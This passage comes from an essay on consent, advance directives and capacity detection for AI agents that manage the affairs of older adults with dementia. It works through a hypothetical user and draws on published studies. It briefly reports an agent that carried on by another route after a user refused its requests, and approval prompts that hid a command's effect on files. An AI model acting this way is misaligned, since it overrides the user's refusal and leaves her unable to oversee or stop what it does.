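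That number could mean that nearly everyone was still happy with what they had chosen, or that hardly anyone thought about it again. An Australian genetic screening project offers some evidence for the second explanation. In *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026) studied 18,212 people who could set detailed rules for the future use of their data. Most had to find an optional page to do so, and fewer than a quarter of them made any choices there. Of those who made none, 91% never opened the page. When the same questions appeared as a step in signing up, 75 of 86 people answered them.

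In the Australian project, 282 people changed their answers, and about 60% of the changes came within an hour of the first answer. After that, events and reminders seem to have prompted changes. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people made 202 changes. Another 43 people made 219 changes after an email warned that the website would soon close. News of a large data breach at a telecoms company had no visible effect.

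If users of AI agents behave similarly, a settings page that Ruth can open at any time will do very little to make her reconsider. A question asked after her diagnosis, or once she has recovered from her hospital stay, is much more likely to do so. But neither study was about people with cognitive impairment, and most of the Australians who set detailed rules were in their thirties. There is also little proof that these systems improve understanding. *Evaluation of CTRL*, which tested an earlier version of the Australian platform, found no sign that its users differed from non-users in knowledge, trust or regret, although it had too little data for a firm conclusion.

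### Running the cycle with an AI agent

Ruth needs a record of each grant that she can read, which an access token doesn't give her. The record could have an entry for each job, listing its limits, who receives her information, when she last confirmed the job and how to stop it. The entry for her health data might read "Your son Daniel sees all your test results. You agreed to this in March."

The agent should report in plain language what has changed in Ruth's life, such as money that has left her account or a person who has seen her records. Current software often does this badly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents that work with computer files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the approval request showed a technical command without its effect on the user's files, so even a programmer couldn't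 give informed approval.

Ruth should get some reviews on a fixed schedule and others after events that might change her mind. Each review should give her the option to widen the grant as well as narrow it. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed storyboards about helpful software to 16 healthy older adults and to nine people with memory problems, each with a family carer. A healthy woman of 74 did not want help with her finances because she checked her bank account almost every day. The people with memory problems were more willing to accept help, and many wanted the software to tell them and their carers about a decline they might miss. These were reactions to imagined situations, but they suggest that a user who at 74 forbids her agent to tell her son about unpaid bills might want it to tell him at 77.

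An agent should get separate permission for new kinds of action. Permission to send test results to Daniel, for example, should not cover sending them to an insurer. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts who discussed having an agent ask only when it departs from its expected path. They left open how large a departure should prompt the agent to ask. This matters for Ruth because an agent that changes her pharmacy one week and her tablet brand the next could end up far from what she agreed to through small changes alone.

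Carrying out a change in consent is probably harder for an AI agent than for a biobank. A CHRIS volunteer tells one study centre, whereas Ruth's agent may have passed tasks and data to several other companies' software. Jenkins and colleagues warn that if a user withdraws consent partway through, another agent may keep acting as though she had not, and the recipients may already have stored her data. An agent may also continue after the user refuses a request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route. When Ruth stops sharing data with Daniel, the agent should therefore tell her which permissions have ended and what data he already has.

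### Why asking about everything fails

To use invented numbers, suppose Ruth's agent takes 40 actions a day, counting each message it reads and each price it checks. If it asks her about every action, she gets 280 requests a week. At 15 seconds each, answering them would take 70 minutes, and she will probably stop reading them long before the week ends.

The agent could instead group the actions by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it:

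| Kind of action | Actions a week | How the agent asks | Requests a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking things up, such as checking a price | 238 | Standing permission, with a weekly report | 0 |
| Repeating a familiar action within a limit, such as reordering the same tablets | 36 | One request for the week's batch | 1 |
| Doing something new, large or hard to undo, such as paying a stranger | 6 | A separate request each time | 6 |
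| **Total** | **280** | | **7** |

Ruth now gets an average of one request a day. At two minutes each, they would take her only 14 minutes a week.

Evidence from real users suggests that the first approach fails even without cognitive impairment. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) recruited 16 people who already used AI agents. Only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make the requests go away. The researchers then tested a system that reused a user's earlier permission whenever a new action fell within the same limits. The system handled 41.9% of actions without asking again. At that rate, Ruth would still get about 163 requests a week, so reusing permissions would help her but would not be enough without further grouping.

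Grouping creates its own risks. If 1% of the 238 actions in Ruth's low-risk group each week don't belong there, the agent does two or three things that it should have asked about. Twenty transfers of £50 move as much money as one of £1,000, so the limits should apply to totals as well as to single payments. If a company that earns a commission on each order chooses the groups, it has a reason to treat ordering as routine.

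For the riskiest decisions, Jenkins and colleagues suggest requiring authentication, such as a password or fingerprint, instead of a simple yes. This would help prevent a thief from approving a payment. But authentication confirms only that Ruth is the person answering, not that she understands the question. A forgotten password could also lock her out of a decision she is able to make.

### A model for people who can review their choices

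Dynamic consent depends on a person being able to read the reports, notice what has changed and revise her choices. A user with worsening dementia gradually loses these abilities, and a well-designed screen can make up for only some of the loss.

Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, criticise dynamic consent even for ordinary volunteers. They argue that when a biobank uses it to seek agreement to every new study, repeated requests may tire people out or become routine, so that a yes means less each time. They also worry that people who consent through a website have no professional with them in a private room to notice if they are confused or under pressure. If Daniel is sitting beside Ruth when her agent asks whether he may keep seeing her test results, she may find it hard to refuse.

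Kaye and colleagues respond to the complaint about fatigue by saying that dynamic consent doesn't have to mean constant questions. A donor can choose broad consent, ask for fewer messages, or take a break if a chronic illness gets worse. This works well for someone who is tired of email but less well for Ruth, because a break that starts when her illness worsens would stop the questions just when her consent most needs checking.

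Mascalzoni and colleagues say the feared problems did not appear in CHRIS. But CHRIS asked its volunteers for new decisions only occasionally, so we can learn little from it about software that acts dozens of times a day. Kaye and colleagues also suggest that a carer could operate the system for someone who finds it difficult. That would help Ruth with the screen, but the person most likely to influence her would be present for every decision.

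Mikkelsen and colleagues prefer broad consent, with an ethics review of each new study and regular information for participants. The review takes some of the burden off the donor, because someone else checks whether each use fits what she agreed to. The idea is attractive for users with declining capacity, but a consumer AI agent generally has no ethics committee to do this checking.

### Process consent in dementia research

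Dementia researchers have developed another practice, process consent, which relies more on conversation than on settings. *How to deal with the consent of adults with cognitive impairment* describes its main elements. Researchers repeat the explanation without waiting for the participant to ask, and ask for her agreement again at each stage. They pay attention to how she answers as well as what she says, and remind her that she can leave at any time.

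The plans for two British trials in mild to moderate dementia show what dynamic consent involves. In *Maintenance Cognitive Stimulation Therapy (CST) for dementia*, staff check during the assessments whether the person is willing to continue, and they can stop an assessment that causes discomfort. *Reminiscence groups for people with dementia and their family carers* gives people at least 24 hours to think before they first agree. If someone later loses capacity, the researchers consult the family carer and treat the original consent as evidence of what the person would probably want.

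Trying something can help people decide about it more than having it explained. The review *Processes of consent in research for adults with impaired mental capacity* describes a study in which people tried out the research before deciding whether to continue. This seemed to improve their capacity to consent, including among those with dementia, and ten people then refused to continue. Ruth's agent could similarly pay one small bill while she watches, then ask whether she wants it to pay the others.

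An agent could also check Ruth's understanding with a question, since her answer would be better evidence than a tap on "Yes". Some research projects already do this online. According to Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues, volunteers for the Harvard Personal Genome Project must pass an exam on its risks before they can join. The agent could ask Ruth who will see her blood test results. If she says "only my doctor", it should explain again, perhaps with a photograph of Daniel, before it asks for her decision. Excluding her after one wrong answer would be too harsh.

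When someone may no longer be able to give valid consent, researchers look for assent and dissent, meaning agreement and refusal expressed in words or behaviour. *Ethics Guideline Development for Neuroscience Research involving Patients with Mental Illness*, from Japan, says researchers should confirm a person's intentions each time, according to their condition. In *Low-threshold support for families with dementia in Germany*, the researcher plans to watch for verbal and non-verbal signs of withdrawal and stop the interview if they appear.

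Reading these signs takes judgement. *Participation of persons living with dementia in research* describes a man who sometimes forgot that he had agreed to take part and seemed to mistake the interview for a memory test. The researchers thought his decision could still count as valid because he had happily told his daughter about the research and thanked the interviewer at the end. A refusal can be just as ambiguous, and *The full spectrum of ethical issues in dementia research* lists telling dissent from a symptom of dementia among the problems researchers face.

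An AI agent would struggle to copy this practice. It often sees only typed words, while an interviewer can see that someone has turned away or started to fidget. Deciding when dissent should stop an agent is also harder than deciding when to end an interview. A cautious interviewer can stop with almost no harm to the person, but if Ruth's agent stops ordering her tablets whenever she sounds reluctant, it could make her ill.

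### What people with dementia and their carers say

In November 2023, the charity Alzheimer Europe brought together 29 people in Luxembourg to discuss consent forms from two research projects. Some had dementia or mild cognitive impairment, and the others were carers or supporters. *Informed consent in dementia research* (Diaz, Birck and Bradshaw, 2025) reports what they said.

Many of the complaints were about the forms. One carer found the document too long and would probably have skimmed the beginning and signed. Others disliked the legalistic tone and the jargon, including an abbreviation that hid that the study involved a lumbar puncture. They suggested short summaries at the end of each section, which would also give readers a place to pause, and traffic-light colours to show risk levels. Some people can't distinguish those colours, so a form would need shapes or words as well.

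They also wanted a person to explain the study, and time to discuss it with their families. One participant said that without enough time, "sometimes you sign out of desperation." An AI agent should likewise let Ruth leave a decision until tomorrow and telephone someone about it, unless it is urgent. These participants already advise researchers, so they may be more confident with forms than most people with dementia, who probably find them harder.

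Long-term monitoring comes closer to Ruth's situation, because a device keeps collecting data after the person has stopped thinking about it. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia* (Peterson, St Louis and Flannagan, 2025) reviewed 58 studies of wearable devices such as activity trackers and location finders. Fourteen raised the problem of capacity to consent. In one, participants needed constant reminders to wear the device and could change their minds from one day to the next. In another, a man refused to wear it on his wrist and said his wife was tagging him "like a dog".

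Researchers in these studies did not always treat such refusals as a reason to stop. Some researchers and carers suggested putting a device out of the person's reach, such as on their back, or did so. This produces more complete data by removing one of the few ways a person with advanced dementia can refuse. Hiding an AI agent's stop button because a confused user kept pressing it would be equivalent.

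Peterson and colleagues recommend regular check-ins to seek consent or assent, and report that being able to see the data and turn off collection gave participants a sense of control. But people commonly wore the devices for seven days, and for a year at most. We have very little evidence about how well repeated consent works over the five or ten years that someone might keep an AI agent.

### How far into dementia it can work

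Dynamic consent suits people with mild cognitive impairment best. Most can still make everyday decisions about money and medicines, and a few well-timed questions a week should be manageable. Starting early also lets Ruth get used to the reports and the stop button before she has trouble learning new things.

Dynamic consent can also work for fluctuating capacity if the agent times its questions well. If Ruth had Lewy body dementia and was usually clearest in the morning, the agent could ask its non-urgent questions then. It could ask about an important change on two different days and make the change only if her answers agreed. During her delirium it should postpone all reviews, and after she recovers it should show her any settings she changed on the ward.

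The system starts to fail when Ruth can answer a question but can no longer follow what the agent does between questions. With help, she might understand that the agent proposes to buy her a winter coat, and make a good decision about it. At this stage it still makes sense to ask her about single purchases, but much less sense to ask her to renew the agent's authority over her savings for a year, because she could not read the reports or decide to withdraw her consent.

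Eventually she may not understand even the simplest explanation at the best time of day. Her pleasure or distress still matters, but her "yes" can no longer renew a grant. CHRIS stops seeking renewed consent at that point. While participants still have capacity, they choose on the consent form what should happen to their samples and data if they lose capacity or die. About 86% chose to leave them available for research, 9% wanted them made anonymous and 5% wanted them destroyed.

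## Advance directives for an AI agent

The South Tyrol volunteers made small advance directives when they chose what should happen to their samples if they lost capacity. An advance directive is a set of instructions a person gives while she has capacity, for decisions after she loses it. Doctors have worked with them for decades, mostly for end-of-life care. Directives for AI agents are almost untried, but researchers have built something close to one for the monitoring devices that families use in dementia care.

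### Written instructions and appointed decision-makers

In a medical directive, a person can write down which treatments she would accept or refuse, or appoint a surrogate to decide for her. Many people do both, because written instructions never cover everything and the surrogate may guess wrong. *PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which even spouses disagreed with the patient about life-sustaining treatment up to 46.6% of the time. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that surrogates' assumptions about life with dementia also seem to influence the treatment they recommend.

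In England and Wales, an adult with capacity can make an advance decision to refuse a specified treatment. She can do this orally, but to refuse treatment that would keep her alive, she needs a signed and witnessed document stating that the refusal applies even if her life is at risk.

Doctors must then check that the decision is valid and applicable. It is invalid if she withdrew it while she had capacity, later gave an attorney authority over the same treatment, or has done something clearly inconsistent with it. It doesn't apply if she can still decide for herself, or if the treatment or circumstances differ from those she described. It also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something she didn't anticipate would have changed her mind. A valid and applicable refusal has the same force as one she makes when the treatment is proposed.

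Ireland has a similar instrument, the advance healthcare directive. Doctors must follow a refusal of treatment in a directive, but they only have to consider a request for a particular treatment. English law makes the same distinction. The Irish Times' *How to keep control of decisions about your own medical care* (2026) describes the Irish directive as setting out choices that doctors must follow, which is true only of refusals. Most of Ruth's instructions to her agent are requests, such as paying the rent or ordering the tablets, so the strongest legal protection for medical directives would not fit most of them even if it extended to software.

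It doesn't cover software or money. Ruth's instructions about her rent would carry the most weight in a power of attorney, and the English form has space for them. Without a power of attorney, a court or a bank might take them into account as good evidence of what she wanted, but they would not give anyone authority to act.

### Psychiatric directives and clauses that bind

People who write a directive for dementia generally expect to lose capacity permanently. Psychiatric advance directives suit people who lose capacity and regain it. Someone with bipolar disorder might record, while well, which drugs have helped her, which hospital she prefers and who should look after her children during an episode. The directive takes effect when she loses capacity and stops when she recovers. She can then revise it based on how the episode went, which Ruth will never be able to do with a dementia directive.

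Some psychiatric directives include a self-binding clause, often called a Ulysses clause. A woman who knows that she refuses treatment whenever she is manic can use one to tell her doctors in advance to treat her anyway. In Washington State, a person who has lost capacity can revoke her psychiatric directive only if she chose to keep that option when she made it. In England, by contrast, doctors who detain a patient under mental health law can override most of the refusals in her directive.

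The argument for letting a patient bind herself to future treatment is that she has already been through several episodes and regretted what she did in them. The main danger is that doctors could wrongly find her incapable and force treatment on her when she is competent and has simply changed her mind.

Ruth's delirium resembles a psychiatric episode much more than her dementia does. She could sensibly tell her agent in advance to hold any new instructions she gives from a hospital bed about her savings or her son. Binding an agent is also milder than binding a doctor, because an agent can keep ordering her tablets but can't make her take them. Dementia is harder, because Ruth may never recover enough to approve of the clause she wrote, and philosophers disagree about whether her earlier wishes should then prevail.

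### A planning tool for technology in dementia care

Families and officials already face a version of this problem with cameras and trackers. In *Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place*, Berridge (2024) describes an informal 2021 survey of Washington State investigators who look into the abuse and neglect of vulnerable adults. Of the 41 who answered, 31 did not know what to recommend when someone lacked capacity to consent to a monitoring device. Berridge argues that families need help to make these choices earlier.

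The website Let's Talk Tech tries to help people with mild dementia plan ahead for the use of technology in their care. The person and a family member work through it together, without a professional. It covers four technologies: location tracking outside the home, activity sensors inside it, web cameras, and companion robots that use AI to talk to the person (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022, *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*).

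The site explains what each technology does and its main risks and benefits, and prompts the pair to discuss how they feel about it. The person with dementia then records whether she would use it, refuse it or accept it on certain conditions. The site also offers alternatives, so that refusing a camera doesn't look like refusing care. It ends with general questions about control, such as whether she wants to be able to pause a device, and produces a summary that the pair can edit later.

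The team invited 110 people with mild Alzheimer's disease from a university research centre. Thirty-three enrolled with a care partner, and 29 pairs, all but one of them couples, completed all four parts with no researcher present. They answered 98.4% of the main questions, and most found the site clear and balanced. But the participants were nearly all white, already belonged to a research register and received $150 each, so we should expect fewer people to finish it at home.

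Some of the difficulties are more informative than the ratings. Depending on the question, four to six of the people with dementia could not answer because they didn't remember the site well enough, although on average only four days had passed. Some thought they did not need the technologies yet and struggled to form an opinion about them. People from 12 of the pairs asked for more scenarios about the future. Two care partners doubted the answers of their spouses, who they said had already reached a middle stage of the disease. About half the pairs found the conversation uncomfortable, though all of them thought it was worth having.

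Sussman, Lawrence and Pimienta gave 24 people with dementia a medical planning workbook and also found it most promising in the early stages (*This is how I want it*, 2022). The best time for Ruth to write a directive is probably soon after her diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment.

People's recorded choices varied a good deal. *"Let's Talk Tech" in the Algorithmic Age* (Berridge and Turner, 2024) reports that a person's view of one technology did not reliably match her view of another. A single box marked "I agree to AI help" would therefore leave out most of what people want. Participants agreed much more about control. Of the 29 people with Alzheimer's, 26 wanted to stop using a technology if it made them uncomfortable, and 25 wanted to be able to pause it. Twenty-one wanted someone to ask them again later in case their feelings had changed, but five did not. A directive that schedules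 reviews should probably let people decline them.

The tool also seems to inform the care partners who may later have to decide. Their accuracy about what the person with dementia wanted rose by 30.5%. Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Efficacy of Let's Talk Tech*, report medium and large improvements on this and several other measures, but the study had no control group. The pairs had also just spent a session discussing the preferences that the care partners then had to report. The second questionnaire came an average of 16 days after the first, much too soon to learn whether families follow the choices once dementia gets worse.

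A larger trial began in February 2025, according to the registry entry for the University of Washington's *The "Let's Talk Tech" Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use*. It randomly assigns 240 participants to the tool or to usual care, according to Veeva's listing. The trial was still recruiting in June 2026, and no results seem to be out.

### What professionals and older adults want

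For *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* (2019), Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues interviewed 20 health professionals and researchers in Switzerland, Germany and Italy. Most favoured advance directives for assistive technology. One gave the example of a healthy person deciding whether he would want a tracker to help people find him if he later got lost in a forest. The interviewees also wanted carers to watch for agitation or discomfort, and to treat either as a reason to withdraw the earlier consent.

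That safeguard suits a robot or a wristband much better than an AI agent. A man who hates a robot can push it away, but Ruth may show no distress about her savings transfers because she doesn't know they are happening, so we could infer very little from her calm.

Chang and colleagues used storyboards to ask older people about AI agents. The healthy group mostly wanted an agent that stayed in the background, caught their mistakes and did only what they told it to do. Many did not want one yet, and some worried that accepting its help would make dementia more likely. Yet when they imagined needing an agent later, they expected it to know them intimately, as if it had been with them for years.

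The people with memory problems wanted a more active agent. They imagined it giving information to their doctors and financial advisers, joining family discussions and speaking up for them when they no longer could. A 70-year-old woman wanted her legal paperwork to include the agent. She compared this to a will, which has to be made "while you have your mental faculties". A 69-year-old man thought the family should settle its differences in private, then bring the agent one agreed set of instructions.

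Their fears differed too. Healthy participants feared becoming a burden, looking incapable, or having someone break into a connected home. Those with memory problems feared that the agent would tell their children about their driving. Carers worried about getting too many alerts, and several feared that the agent would report them to the police. Carers also wanted the final say over the agent, which would make it hard for the agent to speak up for the older person against her family.

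The study compared different people, so it cannot show how anyone's wishes change with decline. Seven of the 16 "healthy" participants also reported memory problems. Still, the study gives Ruth a useful list of things to settle in advance, especially who may learn what about her and whose instructions the agent should follow if her family disagrees. Whether software could learn her values well enough to speak for her is a separate question.

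### A short directive for Ruth's agent

Ruth might write the following soon after her diagnosis, with her son Daniel and her friend Maureen. Maureen is included because Daniel receives Ruth's data and may inherit her savings, so he shouldn't be the only person watching. The amounts in it are invented.

> This directive applies only to decisions I can't make myself. If I can still make a decision, ask me. Start when you have a court order, or a letter from my doctor saying which decisions I can't make. A diagnosis is not enough. A letter about a temporary illness expires after a month unless a doctor renews it. If Daniel or Maureen is worried about me, hold anything new or unusual for 14 days while they arrange an assessment. When the directive starts, tell them both, and send them a monthly list of payments. Daniel can see my appointments and medicines, but stop sending him my test results.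 Pay my rent, up to £950 a month, and reorder the tablets on my current prescription when I have less than ten days' supply left. Spend no more than £200 a month on everything else. Stop moving money between my accounts, except up to £500 a month out of savings if the rent would otherwise go unpaid. Take out no loans or subscriptions and make no gifts. If I object to a task, tell Maureen the same day and stop the task, unless it is the rent or the tablets. Keep those going for 14 days while she comes to talk to me, even if I am angry about it. Review this directive with me every March and within a month of any hospital stay. If nobody has reviewed it by June, continue only the rent and the tablets.

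The expiry date in the fourth clause protects her after delirium by returning control to her unless a doctor says otherwise, so she does not have to prove that she has recovered. The 14-day hold matters just as much, because an infection could clear before any letter arrives.

The seventh clause is a small self-binding clause covering the two tasks where stopping could quickly leave her homeless or harm her health, and it ends in a conversation with a friend. A longer period would protect the rent better, but she would have to wait longer before she could stop payments from her own account.

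Ruth should give this directive to whoever holds her power of attorney, or name that person in it. The directive sets out what the software should do, but it cannot make the bank accept a payment once the bank knows she lacks capacity.

### Testing the directive against known weaknesses

Only about a third of American adults have made a medical directive of any kind, and there is little reason to expect more from the users of an app. Monnet, Pivodic and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of interactive web-based tools to stimulate reflection and communication* that people with dementia and their families often lack information and find the conversation hard to start. The researchers built two online tools to help, one with open questions about what matters most and the other based on a set of cards.

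A company could ask for an advance directive when a user sets up an agent, but a healthy 74-year-old may not want to answer questions about dementia on the day she arranges her rent payments. It would probably do better to ask what the agent should do if she spends two weeks in hospital, which could happen to anyone. Her answer supplies much of the directive. Users who skip even this question need cautious default settings.

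**Documents are vague or go out of date.** Medical directives are notorious for phrases such as "no heroic measures", which leave a doctor guessing. Ruth's directive is more exact, but its limits can go out of date. If her landlord raised the rent to £980 in the third year, the clause that protects her savings would forbid the agent to pay it, putting her home at risk. She could fix this by letting the agent pay an increase once Maureen has seen the landlord's notice. She won't foresee every such case, so the directive should name someone who can approve exceptions to each limit.

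**Directives can be hard to find.** A paper directive may sit in a drawer while a hospital treats the person who wrote it. An AI agent can check its instructions each time it acts, but Ruth's doctor still needs to know that someone wants a letter, and Maureen needs to know that the directive gives her a job. If Ruth switches to another company's agent, her directive may not move with her.

Clinicians seem willing to hold such documents. In *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2025) showed a Let's Talk Tech summary to 32 clinicians at memory clinics. Thirty said they would want their own patients' summaries, and 25 wanted to open them through the electronic health record. Care partners were less sure, as ten of 15 wanted to share the summary with relatives and eight with clinicians. A directive about money raises more privacy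 concerns than one about cameras, and a hospital doesn't need to see Ruth's spending limits.

**The software will change.** Medical experience helps least with this weakness, because an operation remains recognisably the same even if it improves over ten years. Wangmo and colleagues warn that consent to a system that uses AI may not remain adequate, because the system can later gain abilities the user never considered.

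Ruth could add a clause that forbids the agent to use any new ability on her behalf. If an update allowed it to negotiate with landlords, it would not start negotiating with hers. A fixed list of permissions would make this clause fairly easy to enforce. But the clause would not stop an update from changing how the agent does its existing jobs. A new version might interpret "tablets on my current prescription" more loosely, or accept a forged message from the landlord that the old version would have flagged.

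She can't avoid this by keeping the old version, since it would stop receiving security fixes. The company could instead run each new version on a record of her past tasks, without making any payments, and send Maureen a list of the decisions that came out differently. That would catch some changes, but only in situations that had already come up. A sensible limit for the rest, based on English law on advance decisions, is that the agent should not rely on Ruth's old instruction if there are reasonable grounds to think that she did not anticipate a change and would have decided differently because of it.

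### What AI-assisted planning could improve

Hsu and colleagues designed PreCare, a website for planning end-of-life treatment, after watching consultations with 18 patients at a hospital in Taiwan. They saw that the staff did much more than hand over a form. A social worker described one patient who had said almost nothing and then chose to receive every treatment. The shocked family kept asking questions and learned that the patient wanted to die with dignity and had signed for the wrong option.

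PreCare has three AI assistants that imitate parts of such a consultation. The first asks about the user's values, scores each answer for relevance and content, and asks a follow-up question if the answer is too thin. The second answers medical questions using material that doctors have checked. Before the user decides, the third goes through the likely consequences, including the cost and the work for carers.

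Twelve people aged 26 to 73 tried the site with and without the assistants. Eleven preferred having them, and users wrote an average of about 358 words with the assistants and 88 without. They also rated the assistants higher for exploring their values, learning about treatments and feeling confident in their decisions. The preferences and ratings are users' own opinions, and longer answers are not always better. Nobody checked whether the directives came closer to what people would later want.

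This approach should help most with vagueness and contradictions. A user of an ordinary planning website noticed that it gave no warning if he put quality of life above length of life and then chose aggressive resuscitation. An assistant that remembers earlier answers could catch a similar contradiction in Ruth's directive. If she wrote "pay all my bills" and also set a limit of £200, it could ask what should happen when the heating bill is £260. It could also supply the future scenarios that people wanted from Let's Talk Tech, such as a rent increase or a night of confusion in hospital.

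The agent would help less with getting people to complete a directive, because they still have to start one. It also cannot describe software that does not yet exist, though it could discuss the directive with the user again whenever an update affects one of her instructions.

AI assistance can also change what people decide. One PreCare user said she would probably have accepted all treatments, but refused them all after learning that resuscitation fails more often than it succeeds. That information was accurate, but slanted information could change a decision just as completely. Hsu and colleagues had doctors and social workers check the material for balance. A company that sells AI agents has a reason to make it sound safe for an agent to keep its authority, so somebody independent should write or check the questions its assistant asks.

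The format would also need changes for someone with cognitive impairment. One person preferred PreCare without the assistants because the assistants made her want to answer quickly, which left her less time to think. People in the usability test took 40 minutes on average to work through the site, but Berridge and colleagues found that people with mild Alzheimer's sometimes tired after 30 to 35 minutes of talking. Ruth could settle the rent and the tablets in one short session and leave the spending limits for another day, with Maureen beside her both times.

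## How an AI agent might notice that capacity has changed

Ruth's directive takes effect when a doctor's letter or a court order arrives, and nobody will ask for either until someone notices a problem. Her family may be slow to notice. In *The digitalisation of finance management skills in dementia since the COVID-19 pandemic*, some carers said they recognised only in hindsight that their relatives had begun to lose the ability to manage money before the diagnosis. One woman's husband had suddenly started changing their standing orders. An AI agent handles Ruth's payments and messages every day, so it might notice a change before a son who visits once a week.

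### What the agent can see

The agent's log might show that Ruth asked six times in one day whether the rent had gone out, paid the gas bill twice, or sent £2,000 to someone she had never paid before. Her messages might become shorter or harder to follow over the years. The agent could also ask her about a permission she gave last week and check her answer against the record.

Clinicians already ask about some of these signs. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice agent that interviews people before an appointment at a memory clinic. Its script covers repeated questions and trouble remembering recent conversations. A patient may not know that she repeats herself, but Ruth's agent could count how often she asks the same question.

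All of these signs can have innocent explanations. Ruth may keep asking about the rent because her landlord has threatened to evict her, and the £2,000 may be her share of a funeral. Forgetting a permission is especially weak evidence, because healthy people forget most of what they have agreed to on their phones, and English law accepts that someone can make a valid decision and then forget it. The agent would do better to compare Ruth with her own past than with other users. If she has checked on the rent several times a month since she was 74, another question at 80 is little evidence that her capacity has changed.

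An agent's help also hides some signs of declining capacity. Missed payments are the best-studied financial warning of dementia, but Ruth can't miss a rent payment that software makes for her. The agent may learn more from how she handles interruptions to the routine, such as an expired card or a letter about a new account number.

### Money mistakes before a diagnosis

*The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders* (Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) linked the credit records of 2.4 million older Americans to data from Medicare, the public health insurer for older people. About 477,000 of them were diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia during the study, so researchers could follow each person's finances as the diagnosis approached.

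Six years before diagnosis, 7.6% of these people had a payment at least 30 days late in a typical quarter. The disease had a small effect on that rate as early as seven years before diagnosis. It added about half a percentage point at five years, one percentage point at two years, and between 1.5 and 2.2 points in the final year. People fell behind on credit card payments first, and on mortgage payments only in the last three years or so. The researchers did not find the same pattern before diagnoses of cancer, hip fracture or arthritis, so dementia itself was probably responsible. *The Financial Presentation of Alzheimer’s Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, 2020), an earlier study of more than 80,000 people in single households, found missed payments up to six years before diagnosis.

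This is strong evidence that dementia affects people's finances early, but a late payment is a poor warning sign. Even in the last year before diagnosis, about nine people in ten had no late payment in a given quarter, and most of those who did would probably have had one even without dementia. Ruth's agent would therefore learn little from a single late payment. In this sample, about 2.8% of people aged 75 to 84 received a first diagnosis each year. By a rough calculation, if everyone else pays late at the 7.6% rate, one late payment raises the chance of a diagnosis within a year to about 3.6%.

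The effect also varied by race. Two years before diagnosis, dementia had raised the rate of late payment by 1.97 points among Black people and 0.6 points among White people. The researchers think this is partly because Black patients are diagnosed later. A system tuned on one group could therefore perform quite differently on another.

A bank can see much more than late payments. *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine et al., 2025) used records from Lloyds Banking Group in the UK to study 16,742 customers whose attorneys, when registering a power of attorney with the bank, reported that the customer had lost financial capacity. It compared them with 50,226 similar customers on 344 measures over the previous ten years.

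In the five years before registration, the customers who lost capacity logged in to online banking about once a month less than the others. They were less likely to spend money on hotels, clothes or gardening, and slightly more likely to give to charity. They also reported more fraud and more lost cards, and asked for more new PINs. Many of these differences were tiny. The gap in PIN requests was about 0.002 a month, or one extra request for every eight people over five years. By far the largest difference the researchers highlight was in attendance allowance, a state benefit for people who need help with personal care. Customers who lost capacity were about 30 percentage points more likely to receive it, but by the time they received it, somebody had usually noticed that they needed help.

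The order of the changes is useful for an agent. Spending on charity, insurance and household bills already differed at the start of the ten years, and reduced contact with the bank appeared about four years before registration. Financial errors, which look most like incapacity, appeared only about two years before. These lead times are measured to the date of registration, though, and an attorney might register long after the customer lost capacity. Trendl and colleagues had no medical records, so they relied on the attorneys' opinions.

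The researchers suggest that people may forget an existing direct debit and set up a second one, which could explain some of the extra charitable giving. Ruth's agent could check for this in her account by comparing each new payment with her existing ones. The fall in logins would be harder for the agent to use, because a user who has handed her banking to software has little reason to log in.

### Interviews by chatbot

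A person's conversation might reveal changes that their finances do not. *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (Gautam, Sargent and colleagues, October 2026) reported on 153 Americans aged 55 or over, recruited online. Participants first answered yes or no to the question "Do you believe you're experiencing cognitive decline?", and 53 said yes. A chatbot then interviewed all 153 by text about topics including their career, family, friendships and driving, and asked them to make up a short story. The researchers tested whether software could predict each person's yes-or-no answer from the interview.

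They developed their methods on 122 of the participants and kept 31 for the final test. The best set-up used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which judged each answer separately and then combined its judgements. It was right about 23 of the 31 people, or 74%. Its scores imply that it identified eight of the 11 who had said yes and wrongly flagged five of the 20 who had said no. A program that always predicted "no" would have been right about 20 people, three fewer.

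Luck may account for some of that, because the team tried 18 language-model set-ups on the same 31 people. The worst was right less than half the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the best one's accuracy runs from 57% to 86%. A model that used questionnaires, a short mental task and personality scores did better, and was right about 27 of the 31 people. But several of the questionnaires cover memory problems and daily difficulties, so they overlap with what the model was meant to predict.

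A larger sample would narrow the interval, but the system would still predict only whether people believe they are declining. Some healthy people worry about their memory, and many people with dementia don't. *Financial capacity in frontotemporal dementia and related presentations* reports that patients with dementia tend to be unaware that their financial abilities are getting worse, and that their families are often the ones who notice. A user like Ruth might therefore tell a chatbot that she is fine even though her capacity has declined.

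In Gautam and colleagues' study, the only objective measure of thinking was a timed task of comparing letters. The interviews accounted for at most 6% of the variation in people's accuracy on that task, but about 22% of the variation in neuroticism, a personality trait that includes a tendency to worry. A screening system built on such interviews might largely detect worry.

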